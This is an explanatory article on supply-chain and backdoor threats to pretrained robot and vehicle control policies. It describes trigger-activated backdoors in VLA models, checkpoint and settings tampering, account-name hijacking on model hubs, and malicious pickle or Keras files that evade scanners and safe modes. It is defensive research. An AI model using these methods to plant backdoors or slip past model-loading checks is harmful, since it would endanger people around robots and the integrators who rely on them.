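# Security of pretrained control policies in robots and vehicles

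## What a pretrained control policy is and what a threat model specifies

A control policy is the part of a robot or self-driving vehicle that sets, many times a second, what the machine does next. In many recent machines, the policy is a neural network that takes in sensor readings (the observation) and outputs motor commands (the action). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical values set during training. A policy is pretrained when those weights exist before the user's own work begins, often because a company or university laboratory has published them as a checkpoint, a saved file that anyone can download. The integrator is the organisation that builds such a file into a product and is responsible for the result.

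An integrator can measure a pretrained policy's performance, but nobody can tell from the weights what it will do in every situation. The integrator therefore also has to ask who could have altered the policy before it arrived, who could interfere with it afterwards, and whether anyone would notice.

### The control loop

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes a simple example, a walking policy trained for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. In each cycle, the software collects 48 numbers. Twelve give the body's linear velocity, its angular velocity, the direction of gravity and the speed the operator has asked for. The other 36 give the position, velocity and previous command of each joint. The network turns these into twelve outputs, one per joint. The software multiplies each output by 0.2 and adds it to the joint's angle in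 the normal standing pose to get a target angle. A simple motor controller then drives the joint towards that target, pushing harder the further away it is. The sensors deliver new readings and the cycle repeats.

In training this happened 50 times a second, though Dowdy and Chagas Vaz found that the real robot walked more steadily at 100. A rate of 50 is also common for humanoids. The policy in *Embrace Collisions* (2025) sends joint targets at that rate to a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second, so the controller acts on each target about twenty times. A basic motor controller of this kind follows any target it receives.

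The policy is therefore only one part of the controller, which also includes the software that prepares the inputs, scales the outputs and runs the control loop. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoid robots, exports the network with a separate configuration file that lists the joint names, the order of the observations and the scaling of the actions. Someone who changed the Go1's action-scaling factor from 0.2 to 0.4 would double every commanded departure from the standing pose without changing the network's weights.

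### How training produces a policy

The Go1 policy came from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

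$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the expectation averages over the random outcomes that can occur while the policy runs. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used γ = 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its value and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%.

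People write the reward function by hand, and much of the engineering goes into it. The Go1's reward function gave a weight of 5 to matching the requested speed and 10 to a regular gait, and subtracted a penalty with a weight of 100 when a joint passed its limit. The network starts with arbitrary weights, and the simulated robot falls over. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that earned more reward than expected more likely. With 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel on one graphics card, 5,000 rounds of training took about three hours.

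A policy that walks in simulation may fall over in a real room, because no simulator gets friction, motors and delays quite right. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) narrowed this reality gap for a trotting and galloping quadruped by modelling the motors and delays more accurately and randomly varying the simulated physics during training. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz took a similar approach, varying foot friction and the mass of the robot's parts and shoving the simulated robot every 10 to 15 seconds. The real Go1 then walked on gravel and sand and stayed upright through three kicks of increasing force. These results don't establish how the network will behave when it receives observations unlike those in training, though it will still output twelve numbers for any 48 it receives.

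Controllers now also include two other kinds of model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns a robot action, typically seven numbers for an arm: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It usually learns by copying recorded demonstrations, without a reward. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as one that represents the current state and predicts how the surroundings would change under a candidate action. A planner can use those predictions to choose among actions, and a developer can use them to train a policy.

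Real systems combine these parts. *WB-WAM* (2026) is a model for the Unitree G1 humanoid that predicts 32 steps of motion at a time and executes the first 20 over one second. It passes the body movements through a "frozen" encoder, one whose weights are left unchanged, from a controller named SONIC. A tracking policy that updates 50 times a second then follows the motion. Whoever installs such a system relies on every set of weights in it.

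People reuse pretrained policies partly because large VLAs are expensive to train and many users lack the computers or the robot data. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that small changes to reinforcement-learning code or network design can badly hurt performance, so practitioners tend to leave other people's components unchanged. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that few people inspect those components.

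### Safety evidence and security evidence

In machine engineering, safety concerns harm from faults, such as a failed joint sensor, and from insufficient performance, such as a policy that was never good enough on wet tiles. Security concerns harm caused by an adversary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which excludes failures that arise without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

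Accidental failures and deliberate attacks call for different evidence. If an integrator runs 3,000 trials and sees no failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, provided that situations in the field come from the same mix as those in the test. That condition may hold approximately for wear, weather and clumsy bystanders. An adversary deliberately breaks it by picking a situation the test left out and producing it when it does the most damage. A failure rate of one in a million under ordinary use therefore offers no protection against someone who can cause the failure at will.

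*BadVLA* (2025) describes a tampered robot-arm model that, in simulation, completed 95% to 97% of its tasks under normal conditions, within about three percentage points of the untampered model. It completed none when a small block of pixels was added to the camera image. The block made no difference to the untampered model, so the image was still usable. Both models would have passed any acceptance test that didn't include the block.

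Security evidence does not replace safety evidence either, since a robot can still walk off a kerb when its policy has a flawless custody record. The two problems also overlap. Liu and colleagues note that world models make confident mistakes without any attacker, and that an adversary can search for the states that cause them. A weakness that hardly matters because it rarely arises by chance may matter a great deal once an attacker finds it.

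### The parts of a threat model

A policy can be judged secure or insecure only against a particular attacker. A threat model specifies that attacker's goal, knowledge, access and timing.

Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) sort attackers' goals into three groups in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. An integrity attack makes the vehicle do something unintended, such as steering the wrong way in a turn. An availability attack stops the policy from working or from learning its task. A privacy attack extracts information, for instance by copying a proprietary policy from its observed behaviour. Integrity attacks are the most worrying for a moving machine, but availability attacks can also have physical consequences, for example if a robot freezes on a level crossing.

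An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole system including its weights, through gray-box, where the attacker knows part of it, to black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Demontis and colleagues call full knowledge unrealistic and treat it as a worst case. *BadVLA* considers it realistic for VLAs because their developers publish the weights. Both are probably right about their own case. A carmaker's private driving policy is hard to obtain, while everyone has white-box access to a published base model, which others adapt to their own tasks. Once an integrator has trained that base model further on private data (fine-tuning), an outsider knows the base model but not the deployed policy, which is a gray-box position.

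Access means what the attacker can change, which may be training data, rewards, code, weights, sensor signals, or the objects in front of the camera. Timing means when the attacker changes it. The usual division is between attacks during training and attacks on a finished policy in use, but a checkpoint altered after training and before installation doesn't fit neatly into either category. A hidden behaviour that waits for a signal is planted at one time and activated at another, and different people may be responsible for each. NIST notes that the attacker needs some control over the inputs at the time of use as well as over the training.

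The threat model in *BadVLA* assumes an attacker who wants the policy to behave normally until a trigger signal appears, then fail. The attacker knows the architecture and the pretrained weights and controls the training process, as a hired training service would, but cannot change the architecture or access the deployed system. Results under these assumptions therefore do not cover a thief who can access the robot's storage.

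### Where an attacker can enter

Vyas and colleagues use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a software security framework, to trace a policy through its supply chain. The source is the public repository from which a practitioner takes code or a checkpoint. Components are the libraries, wrappers and settings around that code or checkpoint. An entity, which may be a person or firm, assembles them. The build stage is where the weights are trained or fine-tuned, packaging turns them into a file for distribution, and the deployment environment is where the policy runs. The stage names below are from Vyas and colleagues; the other entries also draw on the attacker capabilities listed by NIST and by Demontis and colleagues.

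| Stage | Possible attacker | Access needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Someone who uploads a look-alike checkpoint | An account on a model repository | The integrator starts from weights with hidden behaviour |
| Components | A contributor to a training library | Ability to change code that others install | Every policy trained with the library can inherit the flaw |
| Entity | An insider or a hired training firm | Legitimate control of the codebase | Tampering passes for ordinary work |
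| Build | An intruder in the training system | Write access to data, rewards or training code | Training itself instils the unwanted behaviour |
| Packaging | Someone who can swap the finished file | Write access to the archive or download channel | The shipped weights differ from the tested ones |
| Deployment environment | A bystander, or an intruder on the machine | An object in view, a sensor signal or a file on the computer | The policy acts wrongly, or a planted behaviour activates |

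Vyas and colleagues call the earliest compromised stage the point of infection. If a malicious library corrupts a training run, the infection happened when somebody installed the library, and securing the training servers afterwards does not remove the cause. The five earlier reinforcement-learning attacks in their comparison all assume access to the build, which is a much more demanding requirement than uploading a file to a public repository.

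### Backdoors and how papers score them

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears; otherwise the model works normally. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a red mug on the table, a word in the instruction or a particular set of sensor values. Vyas and colleagues write it as

$$\tilde{s}=(1-m)\circ s+m\circ\Delta$$

where s is the ordinary observation, m is a mask of zeros and ones, Δ holds the trigger's values and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Where the mask is 1, the trigger replaces the original value. On the Go1, a mask with three ones would overwrite three of the 48 readings and leave the other 45 alone.

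Clean performance is how well the tampered model does its normal job when no trigger is present. Some papers report it as a success rate and others as a fraction of what an untampered model achieves. Readers can infer little from a 60% success rate about how much the tampering reduced performance unless they also know the untampered model's success rate.

Papers use the term "attack success rate" for two different quantities. Vyas and colleagues use it for the share of actions in triggered episodes that match the attacker's choice. *TrapVLA* (2026) applies the same idea to whole trials, counting those that show a particular failure, such as a gripper that opens too early. Other papers use it to mean loss of task success, whatever the robot did instead. Vyas and colleagues report that loss separately, as the average drop in score, and the two measures can differ widely. In their results on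 the video game Space Invaders, one attack forced the chosen action 27% of the time and another forced it every time, but both lowered the score by about 73%.

Loss of task success has a further weakness as a measure. If the score is one minus the success rate, the model's own failures count as successes for the attacker, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AttackVLA*. Their figures suggest that this effect can be large. On the hardest of four simulated task sets, their backdoored versions of one VLA, SpatialVLA, completed only 14% to 23% of tasks when no trigger was present. By that formula, an attack that did nothing would score around 80%. An image-based attack on SpatialVLA scored 83% on that task set and between 16% and 34% on the other three, so the model's own failures probably account for most of the 83%.

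*BadVLA* corrects for this by comparing the tampered model with an untampered one, with and without the trigger:

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\left(1-\frac{SR_w}{\widehat{SR}_w}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)$$

SR is the task success rate, the subscripts show whether the trigger is present, and the hats mark the untampered model. Oddly, the corrected attack score also depends on clean performance, so it falls when tampering lowers success without the trigger and is therefore less well hidden. On one task set every triggered trial failed, yet the formula gives 98.2% instead of 100%, because the tampered model's clean success rate was 95.0%, against 96.7% for the original.

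## Where robot and vehicle makers get their policies

Anyone can download a walking policy for a commercial humanoid or a vision-language-action (VLA) model for a robot arm, but most of these are research releases. The learned policies known to run in products tend to come from the manufacturer's own engineers or a contracted supplier, and much less information about them is public.

### Walking policies

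NVIDIA, which makes graphics chips and robot simulators, publishes finished policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with its AGILE training workflow. NVIDIA's *Pre-trained Policies* lists each policy's training task, accepted commands and file format. NVIDIA says all but one are suitable for direct use on real robots. The exception takes the robot's linear velocity as an input, which real robots usually cannot estimate accurately without extra hardware. The Go1 policy described earlier also used linear velocity, and it walked outdoors. The list does not include fall rates, tested surfaces or known failures.

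NVIDIA also distributes example policies for its simulator, Isaac Sim. *Reinforcement Learning Policies Examples in Isaac Sim* covers walking policies for four robots, including the Unitree H1 humanoid and Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, and an arm policy that opens a drawer. Users can steer the simulated walkers from a keyboard and download the policy files. For three of the walkers, NVIDIA supplies a separate policy for each of two physics engines, and the software loads the one that matches the engine in use. NVIDIA does not claim that either Spot policy would work on a real Spot, where the physics differs from both simulations.

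Robot makers often publish tools and instructions for training a policy. Unitree's repository unitree_rl_lab contains training environments for three of its robots, instructions for testing the trained policy in a second simulator, and a program that runs the policy on the robot. The user has to shut down the robot's on-board control program before running the policy there. Booster Robotics' *Booster Gym* covers training and deployment on the T1, and LimX Dynamics' *TRON1 RL Training and Deployment Guide(Isaac Lab)* does the same for a two-legged robot. An integrator who trains a policy this way can read the reward function and simulator settings, which a downloaded checkpoint may not include.

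Boston Dynamics' Spot robot is a well-documented case of a learned policy in a product. Its older controller evaluated dozens of candidate step patterns in under a millisecond by predicting how the robot would move under each, then used the best. *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that a learned policy now handles the part of that decision that engineers found hard to program, while the existing model-based controller does the rest. The company trained the policy in over a million simulations and then ran it on an internal fleet that logs more than 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell in a way that engineers could reproduce in simulation, they added the case to the training or test set. Customers received the policy in a software update.

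That is far more testing than any of the downloadable walking policies come with, but outsiders learn little from it about how reliable the new policy is. Boston Dynamics says the old controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls and gives no corresponding figure for the new one.

Researchers who want to run their own network on Spot need a separate licence. Boston Dynamics' *RL Researcher Kit* provides control of individual joints and a simulated Spot to train on. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the kit for what they call the first public demonstration of an end-to-end learned policy on the robot with public training code.

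### Reinforcement-learning collections

A model hub is a website where anyone with an account can publish model files. The team behind Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, publishes a collection of trained policies, or agents, on Hugging Face's hub. Hugging Face gives the number as more than 150, while *rl-baselines3-zoo*, DLR-RM's documentation for the training framework, gives it as more than 200. The agents play Atari games or control simple simulated bodies. They would not be used in a vehicle, but the collection shows what usually accompanies a published policy.

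The upload tool automatically writes a description called a model card. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing Hopper-v3*, the card for a simulated one-legged hopper, lists the learning algorithm's settings, the network size, the number of training steps (one million) and the command to repeat the training. A user who distrusts the policy could therefore train a replacement. The card has no results on how the hopper performs when it is shoved or a sensor reading is missing.

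The scores on such cards are also weak evidence of how well a policy performs. Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing seals/MountainCar-v0* reports an average reward of −97.00 for a simulated car, but the card's metadata marks the figure as unverified. DLR-RM warns that its own published results come from a single training run and are not a quantitative benchmark.

CleanRL's *Model Zoo* works similarly for another library and describes its support for the hub as experimental. The checkpoints in skrl's *Hugging Face integration* are closer to robotics, since some come from Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's training software for robots. skrl suggests using them for comparison, for collecting data, or as a starting point for training an agent on a similar task. This last use can leave third-party weights in a controller that its developer considers their own work.

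### Base models for manipulation

OpenVLA is a VLA for robot arms with seven billion parameters. According to its model card, it works unchanged only on combinations of robot and setting that occurred in its training data, and its developers recommend fine-tuning it for anything else. Other widely used base models are NVIDIA's GR00T series and the π ("pi") series from the company Physical Intelligence. Hugging Face distributes a version of π0.5, a π model, through its robotics library, LeRobot.

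Some base models are built on another company's model. According to RoboHorizon's *Unitree's G1 Robot Ditches Kung Fu for Actually Useful Skills* (2026), Unitree made UnifoLM-VLA-0, its model for the G1, by training Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on robot data. An integrator who fine-tunes Unitree's release therefore depends on two earlier training efforts and can inspect only part of either. Unitree's Hugging Face account offers 138 datasets and seven models, which is a lot for this field, but the datasets don't cover the data Alibaba used.

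Developers usually support a base model with its success rate on a benchmark. Unitree reports that *UnifoLM-VLA-0* averages 98.7% on LIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks, against 97.1% for a fine-tuned OpenVLA, 97.0% for GR00T-N1.6 and 96.9% for π0.5. These figures come from the developers' own papers and project pages. *BadVLA* showed that differences of this size don't indicate whether someone has tampered with a model.

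The licence can determine whether a manufacturer may use a released model in a product. Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026) model card forbids commercial use and leaves legal compliance to the user. Little is known about which commercial robots, if any, run published base models, because manufacturers have no general duty to disclose where their weights came from.

### Vehicles

Openpilot, from the American company comma.ai, is the clearest open example of a learned driving policy on public roads. It runs on a device that the car's owner installs, and it controls steering and speed in more than 300 car models while the driver keeps watch. The weights ship with the source code. The project's notice describes openpilot as alpha-quality research software and "not a product". An owner who installs it is in effect the integrator, but probably lacks the means to do an integrator's work.

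Autoware, maintained by a non-profit foundation, and Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, are complete open driving stacks with a more modular design. Their neural networks have mainly done perception, such as finding other vehicles in laser scans, while conventional code has done most of the planning and control. Tampered perception weights could still cause a crash by making the software miss a pedestrian, but they would not set the steering angle directly. Companies build vehicles on Autoware, and Baidu runs a robotaxi service, but the public repositories don't show which weights any particular vehicle uses.

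A carmaker can also buy a driving policy under contract. Nissan announced in 2025 that its driver-assistance system for fiscal year 2027 would use software from Wayve, a British company whose driving model learns from data end to end. The announcement did not specify whether Nissan would receive the weights and training records or only a finished program. A contract customer can negotiate for test evidence and audit rights, which do not come with a free download, but outsiders seldom see what it obtained.

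### Ways of reusing a policy

Running a policy unchanged takes the least work, as long as the machine and software match those used in training. ZeyuLing's *Motius HumanoidGPT G1* packages a motion-tracking policy that needs observations 50 times a second and returns commands for 29 joints. The user has to apply these commands in the stated order and with the stated motor settings.

The G1 example in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* fine-tunes the π0.5 base model on the user's recordings for 3,000 steps, with 32 examples in each step. Training can change every part of the network. A second command then runs the fine-tuned model on a physical robot.

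In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student may be smaller or have poorer sensors. In one pair from NVIDIA's G1 collection, the teacher is the policy that receives the robot's true velocity. The student lacks that reading but can compensate by using a memory of past observations. If an integrator distils a teacher that a third party has handled, it deploys new weights that no third party has handled, but the student's behaviour is still copied from that teacher.

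A downloaded policy can also serve as a training partner, such as the opponent in a game or another road user in simulated traffic. The partner never becomes part of the product, but Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, treat it as a possible attacker. It needs only the access a harmless partner has, which is to see its own observations and choose its own actions.

A world model can replace the simulator. Unitree's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025) generates synthetic training data, and comma.ai has trained driving policies for openpilot inside a learned world model. The policy then learns from the world model's predictions, including the wrong ones. World models can also be built from earlier models. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, a 34-billion-parameter model that generates robot scenes and video, started from the weights of EMU3.5.

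| Way of reuse | What the integrator typically has | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
| Running unchanged | Weights, input and output settings, sometimes the training task | Failure rates, and tests on the integrator's own machine and site |
| Fine-tuning | Base weights, a training script, benchmark scores | A full record of earlier training, and evidence of which old behaviours remain |
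| Distillation | A teacher that can supply an action for any observation | Knowledge of how the teacher acts outside the situations used for distillation |
| Training partner | A policy that acts in the shared environment | The partner's reward function and training history |
| World model as simulator | A predictor and perhaps some of its data | A map of where the predictions go wrong |

### Attacks at the point of download

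According to Hugging Face's documentation, Stable-Baselines3's download function requires a repository name, which begins with the account name, and a filename. Neither depends on the file's contents, so if the contents change, the same command fetches the new version unless the user specifies a revision.

The easiest attack is to open an account with a name close to a known publisher's and wait for someone to mistype or misread it. More convincingly, an attacker can copy a real policy, alter it and publish it as a conversion or a convenient package. Honest people often republish policies this way without altering them. ZeyuLing's package, under an individual's account, contains what its card calls the official Humanoid-GPT policy. cagataycali's *ProtoMotions GTP* offers a G1 motion tracker and credits NVIDIA's ProtoMotions project. The text of OpenVLA's card also appears under a second account.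 Nothing suggests that any of the three is malicious, but they show that an unfamiliar account name is a poor warning sign, because users see so many legitimate ones.

An attacker doesn't need the original training data to alter a policy. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a small set of poisoned recordings to plant backdoors in policies for simulated control tasks. They assume an attacker who modifies a finished policy and passes it on to unsuspecting users. The attacker must also be able to insert the trigger into the policy's observations later, which may be harder than altering the policy for someone who can only upload files.

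Two disclosures concern names that once belonged to legitimate publishers. Legit Security, a software-security company, published the first in 2023 and called the attack AI-Jacking. When the owner of a Hugging Face account renamed it, the site redirected requests for the old name to the new one, so existing download commands kept working. But the old name also became available, and anyone who registered it and created a repository with the original title overrode the redirect. The same commands then downloaded the new owner's files.

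In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that deleted Hugging Face accounts left a similar opening. Its researchers registered abandoned account names that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still pointed to, and uploaded models containing their own code. When they deployed those models through the catalogues, the code gave them access to the environments where the models ran. The same route would also deliver altered weights. Of the two cases, this one is more troubling for an integrator, because a user who picked the model from a large cloud provider's catalogue would have had no reason to check who owned the account name on Hugging Face.

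To take over a live publisher account, an attacker needs its password or an access token, a string that lets a program act for the account. In 2023 Lasso Security found more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face tokens leaked in public code, some of which could be used to change the repositories of well-known organisations.

None of these disclosures involved a robot or vehicle policy, and researchers created the tampered policies in *BadVLA*, *TrojanTO* and *Fox in the Henhouse* themselves. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a malicious control policy in circulation. This is only mildly reassuring, since ordinary tests would miss a well-made backdoor. When Booster Robotics announced a new humanoid on a robotics forum (Chen, *Meet Booster T2*), a reader asked whether its software came with any adversarial evaluation of the policy. The reader, who maintains tools for such evaluation,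 said they could not yet answer the question for their own work.

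## How a policy is packaged, signed and loaded

A trained walking policy passes through several files and programs before it moves a robot. An attacker who can change any one of them can change how the robot moves, sometimes without modifying the weights.

### From checkpoint to settings file

NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim* uses the example of a policy that makes the Unitree H1 humanoid walk on flat ground. Training in Isaac Lab produces a checkpoint and two settings files, one for the network and one for the robot and its simulated surroundings.

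The checkpoint is usually a state dictionary, which lists the network's weight arrays by name. NVIDIA's checkpoint for the G1 also holds the iteration count and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, so that developers can resume training. A state dictionary does not include the program that connects the arrays into a working network. In the forum post *Issues deploying pretrained policies in Isaac Sim*, a user reports getting an error when loading a state dictionary where the simulator needed an exported network. The user also could not work out how many observations the policy needed or what they were.

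Exporting the policy adds the missing program. TorchScript, the export format of the machine-learning library PyTorch, stores the network so it can run without the original Python code. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores it as a graph of standard mathematical operations, which software in other languages can run. NVIDIA's G1 collection includes both formats.

NVIDIA also puts the input normaliser in its TorchScript files. A normaliser typically rescales each reading o using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that reading during training:

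$$\hat{o}_i=\frac{o_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Without this step, the policy's weights receive numbers on a scale that never occurred in training. Someone who doubled a sensor's σ would halve the apparent size of every change in its readings.

The exported H1 policy takes 69 numbers as input, of the same kinds as the Go1's 48 but for 19 joints instead of 12. The weights do not label these inputs, and the network will accept any 69 numbers in any order. The controller's code puts them in the right order, and a settings file, env.yaml, supplies most of the other details, including the simulation rate (200 steps a second), each joint's default angle, the stiffness and damping of the motor control, and an action scale of 0.5.

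NVIDIA requires a settings file to run its TorchScript policies in a second simulator, MuJoCo, and on real robots. According to NVIDIA's *Sim-to-MuJoCo Transfer*, the MuJoCo software reads the arrangement of observations and actions from an exported descriptor file, so a new task requires no code changes. Editing the descriptor therefore has much the same effect as editing the controller.

NVIDIA's debugging advice describes faults caused by accidental errors in such settings. A simulated ANYmal quadruped fell over when its joint commands were in the wrong order. A wrong default ankle angle made the H1 humanoid walk on tiptoe, and stiffness and damping values that were too low made its arms swing too far. An attacker could cause any of these faults deliberately by changing the settings, and checking the policy's weights would not reveal the change.

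The ANYmal example also depends on a second neural network, which converts the policy's joint targets into motor torques. NVIDIA distributes this network as a separate TorchScript file, so an integrator who checks only the walking policy will not have checked it.

### One changed setting

The H1's control code computes joint targets as the Go1's does, from the default angle, the action scale s and the network's output a:

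$$q_{\text{target}}=q_{\text{default}}+s\,a$$

Suppose a developer trained a policy with a scale of 0.25, and the network outputs 1.2 for the H1's knee, which has a default angle of 0.79 radians. The target angle is then 1.09 radians, which is 0.3 radians (17 degrees) past the default. If someone changes the scale to 0.5, the same output moves the target to 1.39 radians, which is 0.6 radians (34 degrees) past the default. The knee has a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, so for a leg at rest in its default position, the change would raise the initial torque from 60 to 120 newton-metres.

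The weights file is the same in both cases, and so is its hash, a short string computed from a file's contents to check whether the file has changed. A reviewer might also miss the new setting, since 0.5 is the correct value for NVIDIA's H1 policy. The robot's next movements are harder to predict, because the policy receives the larger movement in its next observation and may partly correct for it, but it learned to make corrections at the smaller scale and may overshoot again.

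### What exporters put in the package

Engineers often rewrite the calculations around a network by hand when they move it to a robot. NVIDIA's *LEAPP* describes a tool meant to avoid this by exporting the steps before and after the network, such as normalisation, unit conversion and clipping (limiting values to a set range). According to Isaac Lab's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP*, the exported folder contains the model (usually in ONNX format), a description of its inputs, outputs and connections, and a file of starting values for any memory the policy has. It also includes a diagram of the whole pipeline, which the developer can inspect.

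Bellicoso and Wollschläger, in *Exploy*, take this further by putting all the calculations from the robot's state to its motor commands into a single ONNX file. They object that most exported policies only map raw observations to raw actions and leave out the calculations around the network. Exploy comes with a C++ controller and a package for ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used set of robot software libraries. RAI Institute's *Controller Tutorial* explains that in each cycle the controller reads the robot's state and the operator's command, runs the ONNX file, writes the joint targets and records data. The integrator still has to write the code that connects the controller to a particular robot's sensors and motors. If that code swaps two joints, the robot will move wrongly even though the ONNX file is intact.

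A third arrangement stores the settings as labels inside the ONNX file. Asimov's humanoid firmware reads the action scales, motor gains and standing pose from these labels, so replacing the file updates all of them at once. A single hash covers both the network and its settings, so checking it would expose the change from 0.25 to 0.5. But an attacker who can replace the file also controls how hard the motors push.

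| Package | Contents | Still needed | Can loading it run hidden code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint (PyTorch) | Weights, optimiser state | Network code and settings | Yes, unless the loader restricts it |
| TorchScript from NVIDIA's G1 collection | Network, weights, normaliser | Settings file | Possibly, since the format can include executable content |
| ONNX, network only | Graph of operations, weights | Input preparation, output scaling, gains | Unlikely with standard operations |
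| ONNX from Exploy | The above, plus observation and action processing | Code for the robot's sensors and motors | Unlikely with standard operations |
| Safetensors | Arrays of numbers | Network code and settings | No, but the separate network code can |

Exporters check only for conversion errors. LEAPP records a short simulated run, five steps by default, and checks that the exported model gives the same outputs as the original on that data. An accurate export of a backdoored model would keep the backdoor and still pass. NVIDIA's *Runtime and validation* describes further checks on the names, shapes and connections of inputs and outputs, but changing an action scale doesn't affect any of these.

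Checks of this kind can also miss accidental errors. *sonic agibot x2 port* adapted an existing humanoid controller to another robot, but had the numbers that describe a rotation in the wrong order. The error passed a test that compared outputs within a tolerance, and for a time it looked like a problem with the simulated physics. A deliberate error can probably escape notice in the same way.

### Code that runs when a file loads

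A model file can do harm before the policy produces any action. PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects as instructions for rebuilding them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions when a program loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with stored arguments. Legitimate files need this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and it will run with all the permissions of the program that loads the file. The instructions can then rebuild a working policy, so the user may notice nothing.

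People have publicised this danger since 2011, and researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control of the computer that loads them. A program that unpickles data from a network has the same weakness. A later section describes such a flaw in the LeRobot policy server.

Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that accepts only arrays, simple values and a short list of approved functions. But in a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% contained a file that this loader rejects. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load, which leaves their users without its protection.

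Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as an alternative. A safetensors file holds weights and no instructions, so an attacker cannot hide a program in it. An attacker can still put a backdoor in the weights, because altered weights are also ordinary numbers. The user also needs the code that defines the network, and Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that getting this code from an unverified source brings back the risk of running an attacker's code.

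Digregorio and colleagues consider hidden code unlikely in ONNX because its models can use only a limited set of operations. However, developers can extend that set with external libraries, which are programs and need checking too. Kellas and colleagues know of ways to abuse ONNX in particular settings but know of no real attacks. They list TorchScript among the formats that can contain executable content. Exporting a pickle checkpoint to TorchScript therefore doesn't turn it into plain data, and the export requires opening the pickle file anyway.

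Settings files also deserve some suspicion. Although they are plain text, their safety depends on how a program interprets them. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in two tools that claimed to load complete models safely from JSON, a common text format. Three were in Keras, a library for building neural networks, and three were in Skops, which saves models from the library scikit-learn. Each flaw let a malicious file run code.

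In one case, the file named a system command in place of a network layer, and Keras ran it. Keras's developers then restricted which modules a file could name. The researchers got around this with a file that used Keras's own functions to switch off its safe mode. In a third Keras flaw, the software ignored the safe-mode setting for an older file format and gave no warning. In two of the Skops flaws, Skops checked one part of an entry and then used another. The third was in a tool for writing model cards, which fell back to an unsafe loader when a file wasn't in the Skops format.

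The developers of both tools fixed the flaws. Robot policies more often come as PyTorch or ONNX files, so the cause of these bugs matters more for robots than the bugs themselves. A format that can rebuild any model has to let the file specify which code runs, and it is very hard to list every harmful possibility in advance. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

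### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools and displays the most serious result. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six exploits, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three "Unsafe" and two, both Skops files, "Safe", although none of the scanners supported the Skops format. The scan of the sixth never finished. Hugging Face's own pickle scanner relied partly on the file's extension. It recognised a malicious pickle file ending in .pkl but reported that the same file ending in .skops was not a pickle. Hugging Face also labelled a Keras model with a harmless custom layer "Unsafe".

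The researchers also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. Of those 53, 39 (73.6%) said they would be more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans its files. The name of a setting had a similar effect. On a scale of 1 to 10, average comfort with a Keras loading script rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when safe mode was on, although the researchers had already bypassed that mode. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the field as a whole, but the increase with safe mode is large.

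Most pickle scanners check files against a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can evade them by using a function that isn't listed. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious files that got past two leading scanners. One used unlisted functions, and the other called listed ones indirectly. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses the library that produced a model to determine which functions its files need, and blocks the rest. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Allowing only the needed functions is a better basis for a defence, but a robotics team might well switch the tool off if it rejected a fifth of their legitimate files.

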